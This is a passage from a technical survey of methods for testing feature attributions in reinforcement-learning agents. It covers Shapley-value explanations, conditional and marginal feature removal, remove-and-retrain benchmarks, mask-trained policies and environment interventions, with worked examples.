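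Beechey and colleagues prove that $\pi_C$ has the smallest average squared difference from the original policy's action probabilities of any policy restricted to the visible features. It is therefore the best imitation of the agent, but not necessarily the best way to play without the hidden features. They prefer it to retraining, because a newly trained agent solves a different problem, and to a special "missing" value in the input, because the original agent was never trained to interpret that value. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) adopts the same average because a trained policy is undefined for partial inputs.

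The average sometimes needs a small correction. In a board game, the matching states may include some where a square that is now occupied was still free, so $\pi_C$ can give an illegal move a positive probability. The experimenter sets that probability to zero and rescales the rest.

The 2025 version of the framework defines a separate $v(C)$ for each of the three things an attribution may explain:

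- For *behaviour*, $v(C)$ is $\pi_C(a\mid s)$, the probability of the chosen action.
- For an *outcome*, it is the expected return from $s$ if the agent follows $\pi_C$ whenever it is in $s$ and its original policy everywhere else.
- For a *prediction*, it is the average of the value estimate $\hat V(s')$ over the matching states, with the same weights as in $\pi_C$.

### A coordinate that changes only the estimate

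The 2023 paper uses Gridworld-A, a grid with two columns and three rows, to show why the outcome and the prediction need separate attributions. Both squares in the top row are goals, so the best move is always north. The agent starts in one of the two bottom squares, and its features are its coordinates $x$ and $y$. It loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for reaching a goal, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row.

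The agent spends equal time in the four squares below the goals. The table gives $v(C)$ for the bottom-left square, state 1.

| Visible features | Predicted return | Return obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.5 | 8 |
| $x$ only | 8.5 | 8 |
| $y$ only | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

In the prediction column, revealing $y$ lowers the estimate by 0.5 whether or not $x$ is visible, so the Shapley value of $y$ is −0.5. Hiding $y$ doesn't change the agent's move or its return, because the agent would go north in every state in the average. The contribution of $y$ to performance is therefore 0.

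The −0.5 is correct as a statement about the estimate. An observer who learns that the agent is in the bottom row knows that the goal is two moves away, and so lowers the forecast. It would be wrong to conclude that the agent does worse because it can see $y$.

Noughts and crosses (Tic-Tac-Toe) gives the opposite mismatch. Against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent draws every game, so the predicted return is always zero and a map of each square's contribution to it would be blank. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the two squares with the opponent's marks get the highest credit for the outcome, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block and lose the game.

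### A sign that changes the turn but not the result

A feature can also affect the action without affecting the return, as happens at the first road sign the self-driving car follows. The 2025 paper works out the numbers for this example, in which the car's two features are the direction and the distance on each sign. On its usual route, the car passes a sign reading "right, 10 miles", then one reading "left, 2 miles". It loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving. Either turn at the 10-mile sign leads to the destination equally fast, but a wrong turn at the 2-mile sign takes the car off the map and ends the journey. The car passes each sign once per journey, so the states have equal weight.

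| Sign | Quantity explained | Both features hidden | One or both visible | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 miles | Return obtained | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 miles | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 miles | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 miles | Return obtained | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
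| 2 miles | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The behaviour credits are the same at both signs, but only the 2-mile sign affects the return. Hiding one feature at a time would not reveal this difference, because either feature alone is enough to identify the sign. Both features would score zero even at the 2-mile sign, where hiding both lowers the return by 5 points.

With both features hidden, the car turns left half the time and arrives at a junction that it never reaches on its usual route. The zeros for the return at the 10-mile sign depend on the assumption that the car drives on correctly from there. A trained network might not, and then the expected return would fall below 8. Conditional removal guarantees that the network's inputs at the sign are familiar, but its decision there can still lead to an unfamiliar place.

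Visible features can also have negative credit. In Taxi, a standard test problem, the agent must fetch a passenger before driving to the destination. Beechey and colleagues found that seeing the destination before the pick-up reduced the expected return. If the passenger's location is hidden, an agent that sees the destination is more likely to drive there too early.

In one position in the puzzle game Minesweeper, the squares that concealed the two mines had negative outcome credits. The researchers suspected that seeing a square was unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They checked the behaviour attributions, which were positive as expected. They warn that a Shapley value gives the size of a contribution but not the reason for it, so readers should test any explanation they add. Atrey and colleagues proposed a similar rule for saliency maps. However, the check in Minesweeper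 used a second attribution from the same framework, which is weaker evidence than an experiment on the game.

### Hiding a feature once or throughout

The outcome attribution above hides features in a single state. The 2023 paper calls this the *local* form and also defines a *global* form, in which the agent follows $\pi_C$ in every state. A city might use the global form to find out which parts of the road system matter most to self-driving cars. Road markings may help a little in many places, while an approaching ambulance matters a great deal in a few.

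A slightly larger grid from the 2025 paper shows how the forms differ. It has two columns and four rows, with goals in the top row. The square above the bottom-left start is missing, so the agent must go east once and then north three times, for a return of 6. In the next table, the middle column comes from the paper, and the right-hand column comes from applying the global formula to the same grid.

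| Visible features | Return if hidden only in the bottom-left square | Return if hidden everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 |
| $x$ only | 6 | 6 |
| $y$ only | 4 | 3.5 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |
| *Credit for $x$* | *4* | *4.5* |
| *Credit for $y$* | *2* | *2* |

The agent normally makes only one in seven of its moves from the bottom-left square, so with both coordinates hidden it goes east with probability 1/7 and otherwise bumps into the gap above. It loses a point on each attempt and needs seven attempts on average to reach the next square, which is worth 7 points, so the expected return is 0. If the coordinates stay hidden afterwards, the agent also bumps into the side wall on the way up and loses another half point on average.

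The global form is the relevant one for a claim that an agent needs a feature to perform well. If the experimenter hides a single feature, it measures the loss $\eta(\pi)-\eta(\bar\pi)$, which legitimately includes mistakes that build up over later states. The local form credits features for their effect in one state. Beechey and colleagues (2025) favour the local form because it isolates the contribution of the features in that state.

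Averaging local attributions does not always produce a global one. For behaviour and predictions, the 2025 paper proves that every feature's average credit is zero when each state has its normal weight. This is because averaging $\pi_C(a\mid s)$ over all states gives the action's overall probability, whichever features $C$ contains, so the differences in Shapley's formula average to zero. In Gridworld-A, for example, $y$ has a credit of −0.5 in the bottom row and +0.5 in the middle row. Outcome credits don't generally average to zero.

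### When no familiar state matches

Computing $\pi_C$ requires a probability for each matching state, which comes from Bayes's rule:

$$p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)=\frac{p(s_C\mid s')\,p^\pi(s')}{\sum_{s''}p(s_C\mid s'')\,p^\pi(s'')}$$

Here $p(s_C\mid s')$ is 1 if $s'$ has the visible values $s_C$ and 0 otherwise, and $p^\pi(s')$ is how often the original agent visits $s'$. If the agent never visits any state with those visible values, the fraction is 0/0 and $\pi_C$ is undefined.

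In the local form, there is always at least one familiar state to average over if the agent normally visits the state being explained, because that state matches itself. In the global form, there may be none. Suppose a Pong agent plays with the ball hidden but both paddles visible. Its moves are averages over many possible ball positions, so its paddle drifts from its usual position. Soon the two paddles may be in a combination that never occurs in normal play, which leaves the experimenter with no frames to average.

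The original network could still choose an action from the full frame, but that would reveal the ball to the agent. An experimenter could instead hide more features until a familiar state matches, train a model to guess the missing average, or fill in balls by marginal removal. Each remedy adds an assumption about how the agent would act, so the measured return depends partly on that assumption. Reporting how often a run reaches unfamiliar states would show how much the return depends on it. The problem never arises in the grid above, because an agent without its coordinates only bumps into walls and stays on its usual squares.

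The average can mislead even where it is defined. In normal play, the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height because the agent has been following the ball. When the ball is hidden, the paddle no longer follows it, so the paddle's height is no longer a good clue. But the weights in $\pi_C$ still come from normal play, so the policy acts as if the ball were level with the paddle and may leave the paddle where it is. The proof that $\pi_C$ is the best imitation covers only the original agent's state occupancy. Once the occupancy changes, another policy with the same visible features could imitate the original more closely. The loss in return may therefore overstate how much the agent needed the hidden feature.

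### Available information or actual use

The road-sign table gives direction and distance equal credit for the turn. The table would be the same even if the car's network used only the arrow. Distance would still get 0.25 because, on the car's usual route, a distance of 10 miles always comes with an arrow to the right.

Marginal removal would give a different result. At the 10-mile sign, it would fix the distance and sample the arrow from both signs, so the car would turn right half the time, as it does with both features hidden. Fixing the arrow would make the car turn right every time, whatever the distance. Direction would then get 0.5 and distance 0, which is correct for this network. But the calculation includes a sign reading "right, 2 miles", which the car never encounters. A network that uses both features might do anything at that sign, and its response would count in the attribution.

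According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal removal for almost all uses because conditional removal confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management, arguing that evaluating a model on impossible inputs gives implausibly large attributions to strongly correlated features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that marginal removal isolates the model's response to particular features but often produces combinations that could never occur. Analysts in its study found a still cruder version the clearest, which is evidence of plausibility. That version varies each hidden feature independently of all the others, so it produces even more impossible inputs.

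Beechey and colleagues defend conditional removal by arguing that an agent's response to an impossible state has no clear interpretation. They also consider it only a minor advantage that marginal removal gives zero credit to unused features, because neural networks tend to use every available feature to some degree. This second argument is weak when an auditor wants to know whether a controller relies on a forbidden input. The auditor needs to distinguish slight use from heavy use, and conditional removal can give large credit to an input the controller doesn't use at all.

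The disagreement is partly about what the attribution should measure. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* recommends the conditional form for finding which features carry information under the process that generated the data, and treats the marginal form's impossible inputs as a drawback for that purpose. The conditional form suits a question such as whether a Pong player could manage without seeing the ball, but not the question of which pixels the network reads, which is central to faithfulness.

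For that question, conditional removal has a limit that more data cannot overcome, because the formula for $\pi_C$ uses the network's outputs only in states that the agent normally visits. If one car reads the arrow and another reads the distance, but both make the same turns on the usual route, their conditional attributions for behaviour are identical. Only a sign that breaks the usual pairing of arrow and distance could distinguish the cars. Marginal removal produces such signs automatically but does not check whether they are possible.

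### Estimating the values in larger games

An exact calculation averages over the states for every subset of features, so with $n$ features the computation grows in proportion to $2^n$ times the number of states. Rachum and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 features, which means about a million subsets. They also point out that the 2023 paper tested SVERL only on small problems with exact solutions, not on neural-network policies.

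*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduced FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate Shapley values. To explain behaviour, one network estimates $\pi_C$. It receives a state with each hidden feature replaced by an out-of-range number and learns to predict the original agent's action probabilities. If two equally common states look the same with those features hidden, and the agent goes up in one and down in the other, the best prediction is 0.5 for each action. The network therefore learns the conditional average. It can handle the out-of-range numbers because, unlike the agent, it was trained on them.

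A second network estimates the credits themselves. It learns to make the credits of the visible features add up to the change in $v$, by reducing

$$\Big(v(C)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i\Big)^2$$

over many states and subsets, with weights that lead to the Shapley values. A final correction spreads any remaining discrepancy equally over the features. Outcomes need one more network, which estimates the return for any choice of state and hidden features. It can learn from new play or from the agent's stored experience.

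The researchers checked the method on Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a secret code from clues. Their smallest version has 8 features and 53 states, so they could calculate the exact values. For outcome explanations, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the hidden-feature policy, the returns and the final credits. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be noticeable beside a credit of 0.25, such as those in the road sign example. Errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate. The researchers also obtained low errors for behaviour and predictions in a version with 15 features and over 100,000 states, about the largest for which they could calculate exact values.

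They then trained the networks on much larger versions, where nobody can calculate the exact values. The table gives the final training loss of the network that estimates the credits.

| Features | States (at least) | Loss, behaviour | Loss, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 0.0013 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 0.0010 | 0.63 |
| 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 0.0019 | 0.76 |

Training converged consistently over ten runs in every version, and the number of updates stayed roughly constant as the game grew. This is evidence that the method is computationally practical at that size, but not that its answers are right. Beechey and Şimşek state that the loss does not measure accuracy, because the credit network learns to explain the earlier network's approximations, whether or not those are correct.

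The loss can be above zero even when the credits are exact. For example, showing only the direction on the road sign raises the probability of the correct turn by 0.5, but direction's Shapley value is 0.25. The outcome losses could therefore be rising because the estimates are worse, because returns span a wider range in longer games, or because the features duplicate each other more.

For one position in the 36-feature game, the researchers examined the credits directly. Recent guesses, which were enough to narrow down the code, had the most influence. The empty rows and an early guess that no longer added information had little influence. The researchers caution against reading too much into this match with a sensible strategy, which by itself shows only that the attribution is plausible.

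The estimates of behaviour and prediction credits are also guaranteed to be exact only in states the agent visits, and only with a sufficiently flexible network and perfect training. Nothing constrains them in other states. There is no such proof for the network that estimates returns. When the only data came from earlier versions of the agent, reweighting them by the ratio of the new and old action probabilities reduced the errors. The results were still worse than with fresh play, partly because a ratio for one action does not fully correct for differences in how often the old and new versions visit each state.

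An Atari frame has thousands of pixels, too many to treat separately in an exact calculation. Beechey and colleagues suggest adapting a method that assigns credit to groups of features. For Pong, the groups could be the ball, each of the two paddles and the score display, which would leave 16 subsets. The experimenter would still need enough saved frames that match on the visible groups.

One variant of FastSVERL skips the network for $\pi_C$ and samples a saved state that exactly matches the current one on the visible features. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the training time and removed one source of error. Exact matching becomes a problem when features vary continuously, like a robot's speed or the pressure in a tank, because two saved states will almost never have the same value. The only match is then the current state itself, so any single visible feature appears to reveal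 the whole state, and Shapley's formula gives every feature the same credit regardless of what the agent does.

A network that estimates the average can interpolate between similar states, but its estimate then depends on which states it treats as similar. Beechey and Şimşek identify sparse data as a key difficulty for continuous states and propose filling the gaps with a learned model of the state distribution. If that model is inaccurate, it could generate impossible states, which conditional removal is supposed to avoid.

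## Does retraining without a feature show that the agent used it?

Retraining, like conditional removal, avoids unfamiliar inputs. The experimenter trains a new network without the feature, so a blank where the ball should be is an ordinary input to it. But the attribution describes the old network, and the new one may work differently.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known test of this kind, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, for image classifiers. It has four steps:

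1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, then do the same for other shares of pixels and for rankings that ignore the classifier, such as a random one.

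A good map should make the new classifier's accuracy fall quickly, because it removes information that the remaining pixels can't replace.

The random ranking shows why retraining matters. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original classifier was right 76.68% of the time. When the experimenters replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but classifiers trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels contained most of the information needed to classify the images, so the original classifier's drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how much information was removed.

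The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after retraining with 90% of the pixels replaced. VarGrad computes gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image and scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels replaced | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
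| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Gradient maps did worse than random choice on all three datasets, although they had seemed to work without retraining. VarGrad did far better, but Hooker and colleagues noticed that it tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels spread over the image. A new classifier can guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, so some of VarGrad's advantage may come from the shape of the regions it marks. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a related problem, a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry maps.

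### Available information and actual use

Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label. Each example is

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=1\ \text{if}\ z>0.$$

The number $z$ determines the label $y$, and the vector $a$ is zero for the last twelve features. The noise $\eta$ affects all the features, in proportions given by $d$, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each. The experimenters removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. The original model, a least-squares fit, lost accuracy quickly. Retrained models lost none until all twelve, 75% of the features, were gone. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, because it exposed a bad ranking.

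However, the original model did use the twelve features. Apart from a constant factor, its least-squares weights are

$$w\propto a-\frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2+0.01}\,d.$$

For the last twelve features, the first term is zero, but the second generally is not. Those features reveal the shared noise $\eta$, and the model uses them to subtract it from the informative ones. Without them, the noise returns and the model makes mistakes. A model retrained without them can cancel the noise by combining the four informative features. ROAR therefore correctly showed which features carried information on the label, but it took plain removal to show that this particular model also depended on the other twelve.

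ROAR mostly measures *available information*, which is what some learner could get from a feature, rather than *use*, which is what a given network does with it. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly argues that because ROAR scores a series of retrained models, it indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they test is not the original. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't fall, the inputs may have been uninformative, or other inputs may have duplicated them. They remove pixels in stages because, if there are duplicates, accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy is gone.

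That works for a group of duplicates but doesn't show which member the original model used. In the road-sign example, the original car's network might read only the arrow. If an experimenter hides the arrow and trains a new car, that car learns to read the distance and arrives just as reliably. A car trained with only the distance hidden is equally reliable. Both features therefore get a retraining loss of zero, although the original car relies only on the arrow.

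### Masks that reveal what they hide

A mask can also reveal the answer to the new classifier. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the altered pictures have a blank where the object was. The new classifier can learn to report which side the blank is on. Its accuracy then stays high, and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

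To find out how much real masks reveal, they trained a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this network reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing masks, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

They analyse the leak with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered picture. Then

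$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information that leaks through the mask's shape. The third cancels the second if the mask is hard to recognise in the altered picture. A single fill colour makes the mask easy to recognise, so the third term is close to zero and the leak is barely reduced.

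To fix this, they make the holes hard to notice. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each get 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all the missing values together.

The new filling made the test more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first should rank attribution methods similarly, but the two rankings correlated at −0.01 with a fixed colour and at 0.61 with the new filling. The new filling also made retraining nearly redundant, since the rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for one order of removal and 0.94 for the other. They therefore proposed skipping the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for remove and debias. Evaluating one method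 with it took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

Rankings from different tests can agree and still be wrong, because the tests may share a fault. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAD is also biased towards blurry maps.

In a game, the leak can be even more direct. If an experimenter covers the ball in Pong with a grey square in every frame, the square moves exactly as the ball does. A retrained agent can follow the square and play just as well, which makes the ball look unimportant. Filling the covered area with the surrounding background instead would hide the ball's position, but every frame would then show a court with no ball. The leak disappears if the experimenter removes the same input in every state, for example by disconnecting a pressure sensor, because the mask then doesn't depend on the state.

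### Masks during the original training

Another option is to include masked inputs when training the model that people will use. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did this for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For each text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with words missing.

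They disagree with the usual argument for retraining. They say that when an experimenter replaces some words and a trained model's confidence drops, the replacement clearly caused the drop. Asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on such inputs is, in their view, asking about a different model.

Their own objection to unfamiliar inputs is that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, and explanations based on such inputs can fail to do so. Suppose a classifier learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and an experimenter replaces the word with a special "mask" symbol. The classifier never saw this symbol in training, so its response, and any explanation based on it, depends largely on accidents such as the classifier's random starting weights.

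Explanations also scored differently on the models trained with masks. Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's confidence drops when the words that an explanation marks are removed. For explanations found by random search, it was up to 24.16 points lower on these models than on ordinary ones. Hase and colleagues warn against preferring ordinary models on the grounds that they seem easier to explain, because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme.

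This approach removes the difference between the tested model and the deployed one, provided that the model trained with masks is the one deployed. It doesn't help with an agent that already exists. It also doesn't fully show whether the agent used a feature because, as with F-Fidelity, a network trained with masks may learn to compensate for the missing features.

### Why agents make the comparison harder

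In ROAR, the old and new classifiers learn from the same pictures, apart from the masks. An agent learning by trial and error produces its own training data, so a change to its inputs also changes the experience it learns from. Let $\pi_{\text{all}}$ be an agent trained with every feature and $\pi_{-i}$ one trained without feature $i$. A retraining test estimates

$$\mathbb E[\eta(\pi_{\text{all}})]-\mathbb E[\eta(\pi_{-i})],$$

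where $\eta$ is the expected return and the averages are over training runs. The loss relevant to a claim about one existing agent $\pi$ is $\eta(\pi)-\eta(\bar\pi)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the same agent without the feature. There are several reasons why these can differ.

The retrained agent may find another strategy, such as watching the opponent's paddle in Pong when it can't see the ball. It would then spend its time in positions that the original agent rarely reached, so a small drop in score wouldn't show that the original could play well without seeing the ball.

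Scores also vary between training runs. Hooker and colleagues could measure a difference of a few points because five classifiers trained on randomly masked ImageNet pictures differed very little. But agents can end up with quite different scores even when they are trained in the same way, so one unlucky run without the feature could look like evidence that the feature mattered. The experimenter therefore needs several runs with the feature and several without it.

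Hiding a feature may also make the task *partially observable*, meaning that situations requiring different actions look the same to the agent. If an agent without a memory can't observe the ball's velocity, it can't tell an approaching ball from a departing one. An agent with a memory could work out the velocity from successive positions. The measured loss therefore depends on the new network's design as well as on the feature.

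Beechey and colleagues reject retraining partly because learning may fail to converge when the agent sees only some of the features. They also object that a new agent solves a different problem. This objection applies if the original agent was far from optimal or didn't learn from rewards, because a new agent trained to maximise reward then needn't resemble the original with a feature hidden. For example, a Seaquest agent that never learned to surface for air makes no use of the oxygen gauge. If new agents learn to surface only when they can see the gauge, retraining will show that the gauge is very valuable for playing the game, even though the original agent didn't use it.

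ROAR is also hard to apply to agents in practice because it needs a mask for every training image, and a learning agent keeps reaching new frames. The experimenter would have to run the original network alongside the learning agent to compute the masks, even in states the original network never visited, where its attributions may be arbitrary.

Imitation learning avoids part of this problem because its training data are fixed recordings. *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (2023) adapts ROAR to estimate which frames of a demonstration matter. It trains several policies at each removal rate to avoid relying on a single model, and scores them by their returns in the environment.

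### Retraining a robot dog with fewer sensors

Few published studies retrain a reinforcement-learning agent to check an attribution, and recent examples are especially hard to find. Gross, for instance, tested a fixed policy for sepsis treatment without retraining it.

The closest example comes from robotics. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated four-legged robot to trot, bound and get up after a fall. Its policies received nine kinds of sensor reading, totaling 64 numbers. The researchers ranked these inputs by integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity made up about 80% of the total importance.

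They then trained new policies on only the top-ranked readings for each skill. Averaged over several measures, the performance of these policies was 94.7% of the original for getting up, 99.1% for trotting and 93.7% for bounding. Policies trained on only the five low-ranked kinds of reading reached 11.7% of the original forward speed for trotting and 5.9% for bounding.

These results support using the ranking to choose sensors, which was its main purpose. They are weaker evidence about what the original policies used. One policy with only low-ranked readings learned to get up about as well as the others, although training succeeded much less often. Those readings therefore contained enough information to learn the skill, whether or not the original policy relied on them. The readings were also correlated, so the original policies may have been able to get the same information from different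 readings.

The comparison between the full and reduced sets is also flawed because, in training, the researchers started the full-sensor policies from random poses and the reduced-sensor policies from poses chosen to suit each skill. The better starting poses may have made up for some of the missing sensors.

Other studies retrain agents without certain features as a routine design check. *Auto-configuring Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff in Evolutionary Computation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an agent to adjust the settings of an optimisation algorithm while it runs. The designers retrained the agent without each of three groups of features in turn. Performance fell each time, and it fell most without the features that describe the progress of the search. They conclude that a comprehensive set of features helps learning. But a feature can help learning by guiding the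 agent early in training, even if the finished policy hardly uses it.

### When less information gives a better policy

Sometimes removing a feature improves the retrained policy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera shows the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The network can predict most of the driver's braking from this light, because someone who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. When the network drives, the light comes on only if it has already braked, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to watch the road. *Causal confusion* is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

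The researchers reproduced the problem in five tasks by showing the learner the expert's previous action, for example as a small symbol on the screen in Pong. The Pong policy that saw the symbol predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but earned less reward when it played. The researchers also cite a similar result by Dequan Wang and colleagues for driving in the video game GTA V. A policy that also saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better, but it drove about half as far and had 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the policy that didn't see them.

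This is fairly strong evidence that the policy used the extra input. Both policies had the same network design and learned from the same demonstrations, so an input the policy ignored should not have made it play worse. The usual objection is that removing a used feature might not change performance if another feature duplicates it, but that doesn't apply here because removing the input improved play. The evidence is about policies trained this way in general, though, so confirming that one particular network uses the symbol would require changing the symbol and recording what that network does.

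It isn't possible to tell from the recordings alone which inputs cause the expert's actions. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the two state variables that are real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action. The previous action, which is not a cause, shared 0.654 bits, more than the first of those variables. Once the previous state and action were known, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, so a standard statistical test would identify none of the inputs as a cause.

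### One policy for every mask

de Haan and colleagues therefore trained a single network to act under every possible mask and chose between the masks by experiment. A mask $G$ is a list of ones and zeros, one for each of the $n$ features, and the policy is

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]).$$

The network $f_\phi$ receives the mask and the features, with the hidden features set to zero. The mask lets it distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is actually zero, which the policy in the sepsis study could not do. In training, each example has a random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the visible features.

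To choose a mask by *policy execution*, the researchers draw one, let the policy play an episode with it, and record the return. They fit a linear regression that predicts the return from which features were visible, and in later episodes they draw masks with higher predicted returns more often. With *expert queries*, they collect states where the policies for different masks disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and favour the masks whose policies match the expert's answers.

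Policy execution and expert queries both identified the correct mask in MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After tens of episodes, policy execution came close to the performance of a policy trained without the misleading input. GAIL, which learns to produce trajectories resembling the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. Expert queries needed far fewer answers from the expert than DAgger, which took hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

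For the Atari games, the researchers compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Policy execution then matched the policy without the symbol in Pong and the driving game Up'n Down, and improved on the confused policy in Enduro. Expert queries did not work in these games, probably because agreement with the expert only imperfectly predicts reward.

Training with random masks was not enough by itself. In MountainCar and Hopper, the same network did worse with all its features visible than with the selected mask. Among the Atari games, the network with all features visible outperformed the confused policy only in Up'n Down. A network can therefore learn a good policy that ignores the misleading input, but still follow that input when it is visible.

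The method has limits as a test of attributions. Thirty features allow over a billion masks, so the network must generalise to most of them without training on them. The regression gives each feature a single weight, so it can't represent redundancy between two features. The features also have to be separate. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together with a random rotation, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 episodes, and −165 instead of −140 with 20 expert queries. Pixels have the same problem, because one pixel may show the ball in one frame and the background in the next.

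Most importantly, the selected mask shows which features a policy *should* use to earn reward. An attribution that gave the brake light a high score would be faithful to the confused driver, even though the best mask hides the light. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) also looked for masks that remove misleading features, and succeeded in two simulated control tasks, CartPole and Reacher. Its method is also for building better policies, so its masks would be a poor standard for judging attributions of confused policies.

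### Random masks in reinforcement learning

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) extended this kind of training from imitation to reinforcement learning. Its DQN agent samples a mask at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, so it trains in the states it reaches by acting on masked inputs. This addresses unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar inputs.

The experimenters used the masked policies to interpret failures. In one task, a taxi agent could see its passenger's destination and a description of the passenger that usually predicted the destination. The experimenters trained one agent to rely on the description by scrambling the destination during training. They then changed features in 16 important states. In 4 of those states, they found altered versions where this agent failed but a policy trained without the description did well. The policy trained without the description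 is a useful control because its success shows that the altered task was still possible.

The experimenters had introduced the faulty reliance themselves, and they trained policies for only four feature subsets in the taxi task and three in a small traffic simulation. They call the work exploratory. The traffic simulation also shows that one mask may not suit a whole task, because an agent at a red light should ignore whether the car ahead is moving but at other times needs that information to avoid a collision.

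## What does changing the environment reveal?

An *environment intervention* changes the game itself, whereas masking changes what the agent sees and retraining replaces the agent. The experimenter edits a variable in the simulator, such as the height of the ball in Pong, and the game draws the screen as usual. The trained network is unchanged, and the screen always matches the game's underlying state, so it has none of the smudges or black squares that masking produces. However, the agent may never have encountered the new situation before.

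### Two runs from one saved moment

The most informative version of the test compares pairs of runs:

1. Let the agent play and, at some moment, save the full state of the simulator, the state of its random-number generator, and any frames or memory that the agent carries forward.
2. Copy the saved state and change one variable in the copy.
3. Let the game draw the observation for the copy.
4. Run the agent from both versions with the same random numbers.
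5. Compare the action probabilities at the first step, then the later actions and the returns. Repeat this from many saved moments.

Step 3 is harder with agents that receive several frames at once. If the ball jumps 30 pixels between two frames, the frames imply a speed that the game never produces, so the input is impossible again. The experimenter can avoid this by running both versions with the same few actions until the frames from before the change have dropped out of the agent's input.

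Sharing the random numbers makes small effects easier to detect. If $G$ is the original return and $G'$ the altered one, the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(G'-G)=\mathrm{Var}(G')+\mathrm{Var}(G)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G',G).$$

With a standard deviation of 5 in each version and a correlation of 0.9 between paired runs, the variance of their difference is 5, compared with 50 for independent runs. A tenth as many pairs therefore give the same precision.

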